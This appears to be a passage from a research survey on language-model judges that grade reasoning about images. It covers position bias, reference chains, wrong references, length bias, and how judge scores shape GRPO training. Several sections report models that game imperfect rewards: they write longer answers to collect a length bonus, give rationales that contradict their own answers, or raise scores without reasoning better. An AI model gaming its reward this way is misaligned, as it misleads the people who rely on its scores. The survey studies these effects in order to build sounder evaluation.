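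*Results from Zhu and colleagues. The last column is the share of verdicts that favoured the first position minus the share that favoured the second.*

References made the judge much more consistent if it had been trained with them. If it had not, adding a reference doubled its bias towards the first answer. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the format the judge was trained on and the one it had to use. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references solved the problem, and the resulting judge did as well with references as the one always trained with them.

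The effect was similar for other judges of the time. Adding a reference lowered the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap from 68.9% to 62.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 74.8% to 55.4% for PandaLM-7B, another small trained judge. Current models handle long prompts far better, so the effect may now be small. It is easy to check by running the swap test again after adding the reference.

### From whole answers to steps

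None of these experiments has a judge mark the steps of a rationale about an image both with and without a reference chain. Koyama and colleagues' captions have no steps. Some answers in Zou and colleagues' pairs include reasoning, but the judge chooses between whole answers and writes the references itself. The other studies use only text, and their references are short answers or complete responses. The closest precedent is Zheng and colleagues' small maths test with GPT-4's own solutions as references, which also uses only text and final verdicts.

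Extending the results to reference chains is therefore partly guesswork. A chain should expose misreadings like C's that a reference answer doesn't. It also contains many more details, so a judge has more chances to reject valid reasoning because it differs from the reference. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many valid ways there are to solve a question.

Ai and colleagues' test set has most of what a direct experiment would need, since it includes problems with images, full solutions, and human verdicts on single steps. The same judge could mark each rationale once with no reference, once with the reference answer, and once with the full solution. Researchers would count misreadings that the judge missed separately from valid steps that it rejected. Adding padded copies of some rationales, and some rationales written by the judge, would show whether a reference also changes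 the judge's preference for length or for its own work.

Ai and colleagues' experts saw the full solution, which may have made them too hard on steps that departed from it. A judge given the same solution could make the same mistake, and it would then appear to have improved because it agreed with the experts. Before the experts' verdicts are used, people who have not seen the solution would have to mark those steps again.

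## Changing the reference itself

A correct reference chain shows only one way to solve a problem and one way to word the solution, and some references are wrong. Researchers have measured how much these limitations matter by changing the reference while keeping the response fixed. The results apply most directly to systems that grade by matching steps, because the judge in such a system gets most of its information about the problem from the reference.

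### Matching steps to a reference chain

The prompts that Huang and colleagues published for their judge, Qwen3-32B, fill in the details of its three stages:

1. The judge splits the rationale into steps, usually three to ten. It keeps the original wording, including mistakes and self-corrections, and starts a new step at each new observation or inference.
2. It takes one reference step at a time and searches the rationale for a step with the same meaning. The result is a match, a partial match or a mismatch.
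3. It applies a rubric whose items refer to particular reference steps. For each item it answers yes or no, lists the steps it relied on, and says whether a failure came from a false statement.

The matching gives two measures. Recall is the share of reference steps that the rationale reproduces, and precision is the share of the rationale's own steps that match the reference. A third measure, F1, combines them:

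F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The reference chain for the bar chart has four steps. Suppose the judge also splits rationale D into four steps and matches all of them except the shortcut, "10 is a quarter of 40". Precision, recall and F1 are then all 75%, although nothing in D is wrong.

Extra steps lower precision even when they are correct. If a longer version of rationale A contains all four reference steps and six more that check the axes and the arithmetic, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 40%. Its F1 is 57%, lower than D's. The formula therefore penalises length regardless of any preference the judge has. Huang and colleagues describe the unmatched steps as redundant or irrelevant, but rechecking a bar can be useful.

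This also complicates comparisons between models. Precision was 17% to 26% for the ten models whose thinking the researchers could read, and 33% to 40% for the four whose makers hide it. For those four, the judge graded the steps in the final reply, which is normally more concise than the thinking. This difference may explain part of the gap.

A match also requires an equivalent intermediate result. Rationale B performs the right operation on a wrong number, subtracting 40 from 60 to get 20, while the reference step gives 10. Under the exam-style rubric, B keeps its points for method and arithmetic. Under step matching, its subtraction and division would each get at best a partial match, so one misreading would count against it several times.

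The rubric for an average question has about six items specific to that question, worth 29 points, and three general items used for every question, worth 23 points. One of the general items, worth 6 points, covers whether the rationale uses the image accurately. Qwen3-32B doesn't receive the image, so it can only check this against the reference steps.

### Judges that never see the image

Huang and colleagues accept a text-only judge because the reference steps already describe what matters in the image, and because a laboratory can run a model of this size on its own hardware. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues also gave their judge only text, but for a different reason. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, can process images, but they withhold the image or video so that the judge doesn't reinterpret it. They give the judge the question, a reference answer, the criteria and the response, and they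 tell it to treat the reference as true wherever the response disagrees with it.

Because the judge never sees the chart, it can't misread it. A judge that would have read the second bar as 60 can no longer approve rationale B on those grounds. The arrangement may also limit two biases discussed earlier. Under the instructions, extra correct detail neither helps nor hurts, which leaves less room for informativeness bias, though Guo and colleagues did not measure it. They did check for self-preference and found that Claude Opus 5's score shifted by −0.44 percentage points when it graded itself, so it did not favour itself.

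Judges from three companies agreed on over 95% of the verdicts, with kappas of at least 0.92. Agreement is easier here because about 70% of the questions have a single criterion and the judge only has to compare two short texts. All three judges relied on the same references, so their agreement doesn't show whether those references are right.

The score now depends on whether the reference is correct. Guo and colleagues' annotators drafted 3,466 tasks, and only 522 passed three rounds of review. People who then answered the questions scored 93.1%, which suggests that few references conflict with what most people see. But what an image shows can still be disputed. In one photograph, horses are pulling a plough, and according to the reference, the chains are taut. GPT-6 Astra answered that they hang slack, and a judge without the photograph has to accept the reference.

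The checks in Huang and colleagues' benchmark were looser. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics from the human-revised steps. The researchers inspected a 10% sample and required revisions only if 30% or more of it failed. Experts also regraded 300 samples using the judge's procedure, and the final-answer accuracy they measured differed from the judge's by less than one point. This suggests that the judge applies the references correctly, but the regrading didn't test the references themselves.

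The reference also has to be complete. Under Guo and colleagues' rules, a false detail counts against a response only if it contradicts a criterion. This is reasonable for a short answer, but in a rationale it would excuse any misreading the rubric does not cover, such as a false statement about a third bar that does not affect the result.

A stronger judge probably couldn't make up for a gap in the reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on text by having three judges decide whether a source document supported a claim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge scored far lower without the document than the cheapest one did with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between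 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

A judge can also receive both the image and the reference. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, set up a Gemini 3 Pro judge this way for text, audio, image and video questions. On the 50 image questions, its average scores ranked three models in the same order as each of three human raters did. But the study didn't test the judge without the reference or without the image, so it can't show which of them the judge used.

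### The same chain in different words

If a judge grades by comparing texts, the wording of the reference may affect the score. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a small scale. Its benchmark has 600 visual puzzles from China's civil service examinations, in which the solver picks the figure that completes a pattern. People wrote a reference chain for each puzzle. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, solved six puzzles in a random sample of 40.

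Three text-only judges then scored o1's written reasoning out of 10 by comparing it with the human chain. The researchers used each original human chain and two rewritten versions of it. In one, a language model expanded the chain into three stages: recognising the relevant features, finding the pattern and deducing the answer. The other added human labels for the type of pattern. The judges scored o1's reasoning both with and without its final choice of figure. For comparison, they also scored the original human chain against each rewritten version.

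| Judge | Version of the reference | o1's reasoning alone | o1's reasoning and final choice | Original human chain, reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Original | 6.35 | 7.80 | |
| | Expanded | 6.80 | 7.60 | 8.00 |
| | Expanded, with labels | 6.40 | 7.85 | 7.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Original | 6.60 | 7.65 | |
| | Expanded | 8.10 | 8.35 | 8.65 |
| | Expanded, with labels | 7.80 | 8.10 | 8.65 |
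| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 8.20 | 7.95 | |
| | Expanded | 8.35 | 8.15 | 9.85 |
| | Expanded, with labels | 8.20 | 8.05 | 9.40 |

*Average scores over 40 puzzles, from Bi and colleagues. The judges date from 2024 and 2025.*

The average scores for o1 range from 6.35 to 8.35, although it solved only 15% of the puzzles. Bi and colleagues conclude that judges overestimate the quality of reasoning. But the judges were asked how well the two chains align, not whether o1's reasoning was correct, which weakens this conclusion. Two people can describe the same grid of shapes, consider the same kinds of pattern and disagree only at the last step, so their reasoning would align quite well even though one of them is wrong.

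A better test would report separate averages for the six puzzles that o1 solved and the 34 that it didn't. If the judges gave both groups about 7, their scores wouldn't help tell good reasoning from bad. If they gave the solved puzzles 9 and the others 6.5, the scores would be too high but would still help tell good reasoning from bad.

The effect of rewording the reference is clearer, because o1's text stayed the same. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the judge, expanding the reference raised o1's average score from 6.60 to 8.10. This 1.5-point rise is nearly three times the gap between o1 and the correct human chain, which scored 0.55 higher than o1 against the expanded reference. With the other two judges, o1's average rose by only 0.45 and 0.15. The sample is small, so these smaller changes may be noise.

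Bi and colleagues also report that judges score reasoning higher when it includes the final choice, even though the choice is usually wrong. They suspect the choice makes the reasoning seem complete. The two DeepSeek judges fit this pattern, with scores for o1 rising by between 0.25 and 1.45 points, but Llama 3.3's scores fell slightly in all three cases, as they should when 34 of 40 choices are wrong.

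If all models are graded against the same reference, generous wording may raise their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The higher scores would still matter for training, where a fixed threshold might separate good attempts from bad ones. The ranking could change if the wording resembles one model's style, as it might in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps. They treat Gemini's top score for matching those steps mainly as a check on the annotation, not as evidence that it reasons better. Researchers could measure the effect by rewriting the references in each model's style and checking whether that model then ranks higher.

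### When the reference is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 text-only judges follow a wrong reference or fall back on their own knowledge. They took questions from four sets of factual questions with short answers and replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type, so the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon might be replaced with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

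For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. Its instructions were to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted the matching answer and rejected the other, even when the reference was false. A judge that graded by the true answer instead of a swapped reference would get both verdicts wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected everything would score 50%.

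| Judge | Science questions, original reference | Science questions, random swap | Science questions, plausible swap | PopQA questions, random swap | PopQA questions, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% | 86.5% | 96.5% |
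| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% | 85.7% | 96.9% |

*Share of verdicts that followed the reference, selected from Lee and colleagues. The first column gives the figures from the random-swap test. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions. The judges date from 2024 and 2025.*

Several judges often overrode the swapped reference, most commonly by rejecting an answer that agreed with it, seemingly because the reference conflicted with their own knowledge. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the original, so it could do the task when the reference didn't conflict with its own answer. The judges overrode the reference more often when the swapped name was famous and on the science questions, where the facts are well established. They also overrode absurd references more often than plausible ones.

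GPT-5, by contrast, followed the wrong reference in 95.1% to 99.7% of its verdicts across all four sets of questions and both kinds of swap. It never lost more than 2.8 points of accuracy, which qualifies Lee and colleagues' statement that all the judges lost substantial accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Training a model to reason may help, as the thinking version of Qwen3-30B followed the reference far more often than the ordinary version. Prompting ordinary judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

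Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrides the reference, which is right if the reference is newer or more reliable than the judge's knowledge. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones that match it. A benchmark's designers usually can't tell in advance whether a reference is wrong.

When the question is about an image, a judge that doesn't receive the image will probably follow the reference in most cases. It may have learned in training that Joyce John II was not a goalkeeper, but it can't check the height of a particular bar. If the reference chain misreads the second bar as 60, a text-only judge can't detect the error, so it will mark down rationale A and approve B. A judge that also receives the chart could detect the conflict, unless it is instructed to treat the reference as true. An experiment could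 test this by altering one value in the reference chain and grading the same rationale with and without the image.

Irrelevant material can also mislead a judge without stating anything false about the question. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the source documents for a different question and asked it to find errors in an answer. It reported 20.9 nonexistent errors per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. It also found more of the real errors than it did with no source, but apparently because it flagged more of the text.

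How much this matters depends on how many references are wrong. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,750 multi-image questions from existing datasets. Annotators found that 355 of the supplied answers, about 7.5%, were wrong. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the correct answers and had it write reference reasoning chains. People had to correct at least one step for about a quarter of the questions.

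The models in the study could not have done this checking. Cheng and colleagues paired faulty chains with their corrected versions and asked eight models trained or prompted as judges to pick the better one. Average accuracy was 46.5% with the pairs in one order and 38.8% with the order reversed. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 85.7% to 10.2%, so it was choosing mainly by position. GPT-4o, which had written the faulty chains, scored 45.5% and 19.3%. Self-preference may have contributed to these low scores, but unusable replies could also explain some of the failures. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding errors in a reference.

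### One right answer or many

Even a flawless reference can mislead a judge if it shows only one of many acceptable responses. Kumar and colleagues tested both situations on text with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 500 factual questions, each with a correct and an invented answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer. A reference answer raised this to 0.919, compared with 0.852 for background text supporting the answer.

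Two things make the gain look larger than it is. First, a correct answer often repeats the reference almost word for word, which makes it easy for the judge to accept. How often the judge catches invented answers is a fairer measure, and by that measure the reference was only slightly better than the background text (88.2% against 85.0%). Second, the baseline of 0.645 is unusually low. When the researchers removed the question and left only the answer, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They suspect that the question had prompted the judge to form its own answer and reject whatever differed from it. If so, the judge was already using its own unreliable answer as a reference in the first test.

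The result was very different for news summaries. The judge had to find factual errors in 632 sentences, about half of which were faulty. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge received with the summary | Faulty sentences caught | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
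| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

*Results from Kumar and colleagues; the 95% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.*

The reference summary did not help the judge by itself, and it made its judgments worse when the judge already had the article. Out of 100 faulty and 100 correct sentences, adding the summary to the article would catch about 9 more faults but wrongly flag 39 more correct sentences. By the test in the previous section, the summary reduced missed faults but increased total errors. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracies, but the experiment covers only one judge and one set of summaries.

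Kumar and colleagues think the judge flags a true sentence as unsupported when the reference summary doesn't mention it, even though the article supports it. Searching a long article is harder than comparing two short summaries, and the judge seems to rely on the easier comparison. They present this as an interpretation of their measurements, in which the judge given both the article and the reference wrongly flagged sentences at a rate closer to that of the judge given only the reference.

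Rationale D falls between these two cases, because we can check its values and its answer against a reference, but not its method. The judge might still reject the shortcut even when it also has the chart. If it behaves like the judge that was given both texts, it will compare D with the chain because that is easier than reading the chart.

One way to avoid this is to leave the method out of the reference. For the chart, the judge could receive only the facts that the bars show 40 and 50 and that the answer is 25%. This list contradicts the false readings in B and C but nothing in D. Such a list would work less well for a geometry problem in which one solution uses an angle that another never mentions, because the judge would need the image to check any reading that isn't on the list.

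The judge could also be required to justify each rejection. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source text and required a citation for every complaint, which cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Similarly, a judge of rationales could be required to name the reference value that a step contradicts before marking it wrong, which it could not do for D's shortcut because the shortcut contradicts none.

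### Supplying several chains

The more direct remedy is to write more than one reference chain. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write three solutions to each question, and people then corrected the solutions. A text-only judge, again Qwen3-32B, matches a model's reasoning with these solutions sentence by sentence.

The three chains often contain fewer than three distinct solutions. The benchmark averages 1.93 distinct solutions per question, but its 68,882 steps correspond to three chains per question, averaging 4.83 steps each. About one chain in three therefore seems to repeat another. GPT-4o also drafted all of the chains, so they may leave out approaches that other models or people would take.

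The benchmark's results show that one model can match the reference more closely than another and still get fewer answers right. Among the ten commercial models, o1 gave the most correct answers when asked to reason step by step (73.4%) but had the lowest score for its steps (79.3%). Grok 3 gave the fewest correct answers (47.2%) but had the third-highest score for its steps (84.4%). Perhaps o1 wrote down too little of its reasoning, or solved problems in ways that the references don't cover. Grok 3 may have reasoned well until a late mistake. The scores can't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to read the unmatched steps.

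Without the image, a judge can also have trouble telling a valid alternative from a lucky mistake. In one of Bi and colleagues' puzzles, the human chain rotates a figure and then flips it, which leads to option C. QVQ-72B, an open model from 2024, considered a quarter turn each time instead, which also led to C. A text-only judge given the human chain sees a different method and the right answer, as it would with rationale D, and it needs the picture to check whether the quarter turns fit.

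To choose a method, it would be most useful to know how often judges mark valid steps as wrong because the reference lacks them. Bi and colleagues came close to measuring this when they had judges compare human chains with rewritten versions of the same chains. The content should have been the same, but the average scores for the reasoning alone ranged from 7.15 to 9.85 out of ten. At the lowest average, correct chains lost almost three points because of changes in wording and layout. These scores measure alignment, so they don't show how many steps a judge would have rejected.

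Cheng and colleagues' benchmark could supply the missing figure. For every question with two distinct solutions, a researcher could have the judge grade one as if a model had written it, using the other as the reference. People have already checked both solutions, so nearly every step the judge rejects would be valid. The researcher could then add the graded solution's method to the reference in different words and see how many of those rejections disappear.

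The same experiment should include faulty rationales, because each extra chain also gives a bad rationale more steps to match. A judge that accepts a step whenever it appears in any chain might approve a rationale that takes its opening from one chain and its conclusion from another, even if the two don't fit together. Requiring the whole rationale to follow a single chain would prevent that, but would penalise a sound rationale that combines two chains.

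## Training on judges' scores

Researchers have tried to remove these biases by carefully choosing the examples they train judges on. They also use judges' scores to train other models, which can then pick up the judges' biases.

### Training a judge on short and long rationales

Chen, Yao and colleagues, who built M-JudgeBench, also made training data to correct the length problems that the benchmark exposed. They used Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a solution, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote several possible next steps and completed the solution from them, and the search returned to the steps that looked most promising. The researchers sorted the resulting rationales into four kinds: short and correct, short and wrong, long and correct, and long and wrong.

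Each training pair contains a correct rationale and a wrong one, and the pairs cover all four combinations of short and long. If the combinations are equally common, a judge that chooses by length will be right only half the time.

The researchers tried two ways of using these pairs. In the first, they trained a judge on about 142,000 ordinary preference pairs and 13,000 tree-search pairs together. In the second, they trained a judge on the ordinary pairs, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of both kinds, rewarding each correct verdict. They call the resulting judges M-Judger.

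| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Bare correct answer against wrong rationale | Short and correct against long and wrong | Long and correct against short and wrong | All length pairs | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 65.2% | 52.0% | 24.7% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary pairs | 4.3% | 90.2% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary and tree-search pairs | 15.3% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 34.2% | 76.8% |
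| Ordinary pairs, then reinforcement learning on both | 35.6% | 73.2% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 80.8% |

*Accuracy of the judge, from Chen, Yao and colleagues. The first four columns of figures are from M-JudgeBench.*

Accuracy on the length pairs rose from 24.7% to 44.5%, but more than 90% of the gain came from the pairs with a bare answer, and the trained judge still did worse than chance on those. When both responses were full rationales of different lengths, its average accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 62.3%.

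Training on the ordinary pairs made the judge more biased toward shorter rationales. It chose the shorter of two rationales 82% of the time, up from 57%, while its average accuracy on those pairs barely changed. Adding the tree-search pairs lowered the rate to 72%, and the version with reinforcement learning chose the shorter one 61% of the time. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

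The gains carry over only partly to other benchmarks. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose by 17 points, but the ordinary pairs alone account for 13 of them. When Chen, Yao and colleagues added tree-search pairs to the ordinary training of six models, every model improved on the length pairs, by 8 to 23 points, but five of the six changed by only about a point or less on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench, another test for judges, Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 65% and 66% throughout. The extra gain from reinforcement learning may come from the method rather than the tree-search pairs, since no run used reinforcement learning with ordinary pairs alone.

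### Teaching a judge to rank misreadings

Park and colleagues trained judges to mark down responses that misdescribe an image. They call the result Perception-Judge. The training set has about 3,000 examples, each with a correct response and the two altered versions described earlier, one with false visual details and one that also has broken reasoning. The judge should put the correct response first, the misreading second and the fully corrupted response last. Its reward depends on how many swaps of neighbouring responses would restore that order:

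reward = 1 − (number of swaps needed ÷ 3)

The reward is 1 for the right order and 0 for the reverse order. It is 2/3 both for ranking the misreading above the correct response and for swapping the two bad responses, although the first mistake is far more serious in a judge. A reward that gave more weight to first place would target the bias more directly.

After this training, the error rate of Flex-Judge-VL-7B fell from 23.5% to 14.3% when only the visual details were wrong. Errors on questions that the judge could answer itself fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and errors on questions it couldn't answer fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. The first group fell more, so the training seems to have improved the judge's use of what it could already see more than it improved its vision. But a model wrote the false details in both the training and the test, using much the same method, so the judge may do less well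 on misreadings that models make by themselves.

Agreement with people improved only slightly. Park and colleagues used the questions from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, after removing any overlap with their training data. In pairwise comparisons without ties, agreement rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a second judge, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The reported correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466. A plain average of the published results for the 14 datasets gives lower correlations, 0.30 and 0.35, but a similar gain.

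Most of that gain doesn't depend on the misreadings. In a separate comparison using 10,000 training examples per method, ordinary preference pairs raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Pairs made from the altered responses raised it to 0.458, and ranking all three responses raised it to 0.476. This comparison measures how well a judge agrees with people, and a judge can often do that from the text alone. The error rate of the judge trained on ordinary pairs would be more useful, because it would show whether the misreadings were needed to reduce errors from 23.5% to 14.3%.

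Training examples can also teach a judge to prefer detailed answers. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) had a model insert flaws into good answers about images and trained judges to pick the original. They shuffled the answers so that judges couldn't learn to choose by position. They instructed the judge to put accuracy first and otherwise prefer the more detailed response. One of the four kinds of flaw is incompleteness, so in those examples the fuller answer is the right choice. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 75.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o on the reasoning questions, which are closest to rationales (61.4% compared with 70.5%).

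### How a small bonus becomes a habit

Many of the studies that train multimodal models on scores use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same question. It converts each attempt's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation for the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

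Suppose a model makes four attempts at the bar chart question, and all four read 40 and 50 and reach 25%. Two are plain and two add confident detail about the axes and gridlines. The judge should give each of them 0.8, but it adds 0.1 for confident detail. The rewards are then 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the plain attempts an advantage of −1 and the detailed ones +1, so the model learns only to add confident detail from this question. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because the division cancels out the size of the bonus.

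The bonus matters less when some attempts are wrong. Suppose a wrong attempt deserves 0.2, and the group has one right and one wrong attempt in each style:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 0.8 | +0.82 |
| Plain, wrong | 0.2 | −1.15 |
| Detailed, right | 0.9 | +1.15 |
| Detailed, wrong | 0.3 | −0.82 |

*Invented numbers.*

Here the model learns mainly to answer correctly. As it improves, though, it will more often get every attempt at a question right, and the rewards for those attempts will then differ only in the bonus.

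The bonus can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time in the plain style and 75% in the detailed style, where it has more chances to misread something. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the plain style earns 0.80 on average. The detailed style earns 0.75 plus the bonus of 0.1, or 0.85, so training favours the less accurate style. Any bonus above 0.05 would have this effect.

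Other biases may do less damage in training. A judge that is equally generous to every attempt changes no advantages. Self-preference should also largely cancel out when a model grades its own attempts, unless some are more typical of its style than others. Length and detail vary between attempts, so a judge's preference for them directly affects training. Trained models can also earn higher scores without reasoning better about images. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Vero* (2026) reduced this problem with stricter or more reliable judging.

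### Length during training

Experiments that deliberately reward longer responses show how a length bonus affects training. *Video-R1* (2025) describes a model for questions about videos that earned extra reward for length. Its responses grew longer during training and then levelled off. Without the bonus, they became steadily shorter and average accuracy was lower. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports text-only experiments in which longer responses earned the bonus whether they were right or wrong, and the models learned simply to write more.

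Training can change the length of a model's responses even when length isn't rewarded. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a multimodal model's accuracy reward rose while its responses kept getting shorter. The researchers stopped this by penalising wrong responses that were shorter than the shortest right one in the group. Pi and colleagues rewarded their judge for correct verdicts in the right format, but its written analyses grew until some repeated themselves or never ended. They solved this by giving no reward to analyses longer than 1,024 tokens.

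A change in rationale length during training is weak evidence that the judge has a length bias. A better test would be to train the same model twice, once on the judge's raw scores and once on scores corrected for length, and compare the length and accuracy of the resulting rationales.

### Rewarding reasoning with and without checkpoints

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, reward reasoning without a reference chain. Their judge is a 3-billion-parameter model that gives each rationale a single score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as sound logic and lack of repetition. It learned from about 157,000 rationales that the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B had scored, so it may have picked up that model's preferences as well. The reward for an attempt is:

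reward = answer reward + γ × α × e^(−step ÷ T) × reasoning score

Here α is a fixed weight, and T is the total number of training steps. The exponential term gradually reduces the judge's influence to about 37% of its starting level by the end of training.

The other weight, γ, is 1 if the attempts with right answers have at least as high an average reasoning score as those with wrong answers. Otherwise it is e raised to the right attempts' average minus the wrong attempts' average. If the right attempts average 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.8, γ is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. This correction is mild, since the judge keeps about three-quarters of its influence despite scoring the wrong attempts clearly higher.

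With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on MathVista, a benchmark of maths questions with images, compared with 69.9% when the reward depended only on the answer. On MathVerse, a similar benchmark, its score rose from 45.3% to 48.8%. These scores measure final answers, so they don't show whether the model described the images more accurately.

The weight γ would offer some protection against rationale B, because B's wrong answer would count against a judge that gave B's reasoning a high score, but it offers none against C, which has the right answer. When every attempt is right, there are no wrong ones to compare them with, and this is also when a bonus for style has the most influence.

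Jia and colleagues use something closer to a reference chain. The model attempts each question several times, and a language model then lists the steps shared by the attempts that reached the right answer. These steps become the checkpoints, on the assumption that a step that recurs is probably necessary. About 67% of the training questions received checkpoints, averaging 3.5 each.

This works well if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. But suppose the model usually misreads the bar chart's scale as C does. Those attempts still end in 25%, so "reads 20 and 25" would become a checkpoint, and a correct reading would lose reward. D's shortcut might lose reward too, because few attempts use it. The judge, a text-only model, can't detect either problem.

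The study measures "strict accuracy", which counts an answer only if it is right and agrees with the reasoning before it. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.0% on standard accuracy and 45.2% on strict accuracy. Jia and colleagues report that their training makes reasoning more faithful in this sense, and that checkpoints specific to each question work better than general criteria. Strict accuracy doesn't measure whether the reasoning matches the image, so C would pass.

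*RuCL* (2026) avoids writing a rubric for every question. It adjusts the weights of its rubric items as the model becomes more capable, so that harder items count for more later in training.

### Consistency and visual accuracy as constraints

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where things are in an image. With a reward for the answer and its format, accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 training steps, but the share of rationales that didn't support their own answers also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one example, the model's reasoning concluded "lamp", but it answered "box".

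They then added three scores for the reasoning:

- Consistency: whether the answer follows from the rationale. The judge receives no image for this.
- Visual accuracy: the share of statements about the image that are true. The judge receives the image and checks one sentence at a time.
- Location: how well the regions that the rationale marks in the image match reference regions, where these exist.

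None of these scores compares the steps with a reference chain, so a shortcut like D's would not lower them. C would pass the consistency check but would fail the visual one if the judge could read the chart. This is untested because the researchers left charts out of their training data. Their training judge was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, the model that recognised the elephants in Lee and colleagues' experiment but described the missing financial report as unimportant. Checking a single sentence against the image is a narrower task and may suit it better.

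Kancheti and colleagues treat the three scores as constraints. The model should answer as accurately as possible while keeping the average of each score above a threshold, such as 0.95 for consistency. Each constraint has a weight, which changes after every batch:

new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (threshold − average score)

The consistency weight stays between 0 and 5. If average consistency is 0.75, the weight rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If the average is 0.98, the weight falls slightly, so training can focus more on the other goals. The consistency and visual scores count only for attempts with right answers.

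| Training | Answer accuracy | Rationales inconsistent with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and location added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and location multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency as the only constraint | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three scores, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| All three scores, adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

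*Results from Kancheti and colleagues, averaged over seven benchmarks.*

The share of true visual statements also rose, from 72.7% with the ordinary reward to 86.0% with all three constraints. Accuracy rose by two points overall, but more than half of that gain came from one of the seven benchmarks, and accuracy fell slightly on two others.

The adjustable weights explain only part of the improvement, since fixed weights did nearly as well. Kancheti and colleagues attribute most of it to converting each score into its own advantage before combining them, which keeps a score with a wide range from dominating the others. This could make a biased judge more harmful. In the table of four attempts above, the difference between right and wrong answers kept the effect of the bonus for detail small. If the judge's score had its own advantage and the attempts differed only by that bonus, even a bonus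 of 0.01 would produce a full-sized advantage. This is a good reason to prefer a yes-or-no score like consistency, which can't include such a small bonus.

GPT-5.4, a different model from the training judge, judged the final rationales, so the results don't depend on the training judge scoring rationales it helped shape. The two judges may still share some errors. The paper refers readers to a comparison with human labels, but the section it cites compares how two models mark final answers. Having people check a sample of sentences would show how far to trust the 86.0%. It would also help to know how many visual statements the rationales contain, because the share alone doesn't show whether the model describes as much of the image as before.

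### Training with a reference-guided judge

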